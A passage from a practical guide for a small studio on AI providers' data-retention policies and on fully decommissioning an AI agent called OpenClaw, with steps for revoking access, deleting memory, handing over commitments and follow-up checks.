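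Some uses of the data can't easily be reversed. Instinct's August policy let users opt out of AI training on their information, but the company could keep using models it had already trained, so an owner who objects to training should opt out on the first day. Even after an opt-out, the company could train on material flagged for safety review. The policy excluded data received directly from Google Workspace from all training.

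Human review can also extend how long chats are stored. *Connecting Google Gemini to Google Workspace* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) includes Claude's check of Google's documentation. According to that check, Google keeps Gemini chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years on personal accounts, even if the user deletes their activity. Because a language model wrote the check, an owner should confirm the figure on Google's privacy page before relying on it.

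### Closing the assistant down for good

Once the owner has decided to retire the assistant, the order of the steps matters, because some of them destroy information that others need. The studio should set aside an afternoon and proceed as follows:

1. **Freeze the assistant.** Switch off its schedules and its permission to send or change anything. Leave read access in place for now if the assistant is still safe to use.
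2. **Save the log.** Copy the action log, instruction files and any memory the studio needs to storage that the assistant can't reach. Keep the log for the six months in which a client might dispute something.
3. **List every connector and task.** Compare the assistant's settings with the list of connected apps in each designer's account. Include browser sessions, payment cards, email forwarding rules and background programs.
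4. **Hand over unfinished commitments.** Search the sent mail, drafts, calendar and schedules for anything the assistant has promised or is waiting for.
5. **Revoke access at each service.** Remove the tokens, sign out the sessions and change any passwords or keys the assistant knew.
6. **Delete memory and stored copies.** Use the provider's deletion tools, then send a written request for anything they don't cover.
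7. **End the subscription.** Do this after the deletion, because the settings page may disappear with the account. Removing an app from a phone usually doesn't cancel the payments.
8. **Tell the people affected.** Let colleagues and regular clients know where to write, and remove the notice about AI from the email signature.
9. **Check for activity after a day and after a month.**

The handover deserves the most time. On the day the studio closes the assistant, a client might be expecting revised drawings on Friday, a contractor might not have confirmed a site visit, and an invoice reminder might be scheduled to go out every month. Each of these needs to be listed with a designer's name and a date. The assistant can draft the list before it loses read access, but a designer should check it against the sent mail, because the assistant will leave out any promise that isn't in its memory.

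If the assistant has its own email address, the studio should keep the address open for a few months and forward its mail to a designer. Clients will reply to old messages, and some services may send password resets there.

OpenClaw's uninstaller lets the owner choose whether to remove the background service, the stored state, the workspace and the Mac app, but selects only the service by default. The workspace contains the memory files, so accepting the default leaves them on the disk. The command "openclaw uninstall --dry-run --all" previews a complete removal without deleting anything. Deleting the state folder by hand is riskier because it can also delete the workspace.

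The owner should uninstall the service before removing the command-line program, although OpenClaw has manual instructions for when the program is gone but the service is still running. The uninstaller reports any part it failed to remove, so the owner should read its final messages. Removing the software doesn't revoke its tokens at Google or Microsoft, so a token in an old backup could still work. The model's provider may also have copies of the messages OpenClaw sent to it, and the owner would need to request their deletion separately.

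After a day, the deputy checks for work that started overnight. The deputy opens each account's connected-apps and sign-in pages, then looks for new sent messages, calendar changes and file edits. If a computer ran OpenClaw, the deputy also restarts it and confirms that the Gateway hasn't come back.

After a month, the deputy repeats this check and also reviews the bank statement, since by then any monthly task should have run and the next subscription payment should have come due. The deputy also asks whether anyone has received a summary or reminder from the old assistant. If one has arrived but the accounts show no new access, the provider probably still has stored copies, and the studio should repeat its deletion request with the message attached. If an account shows a new sign-in or action, the deputy should return to the emergency procedure.
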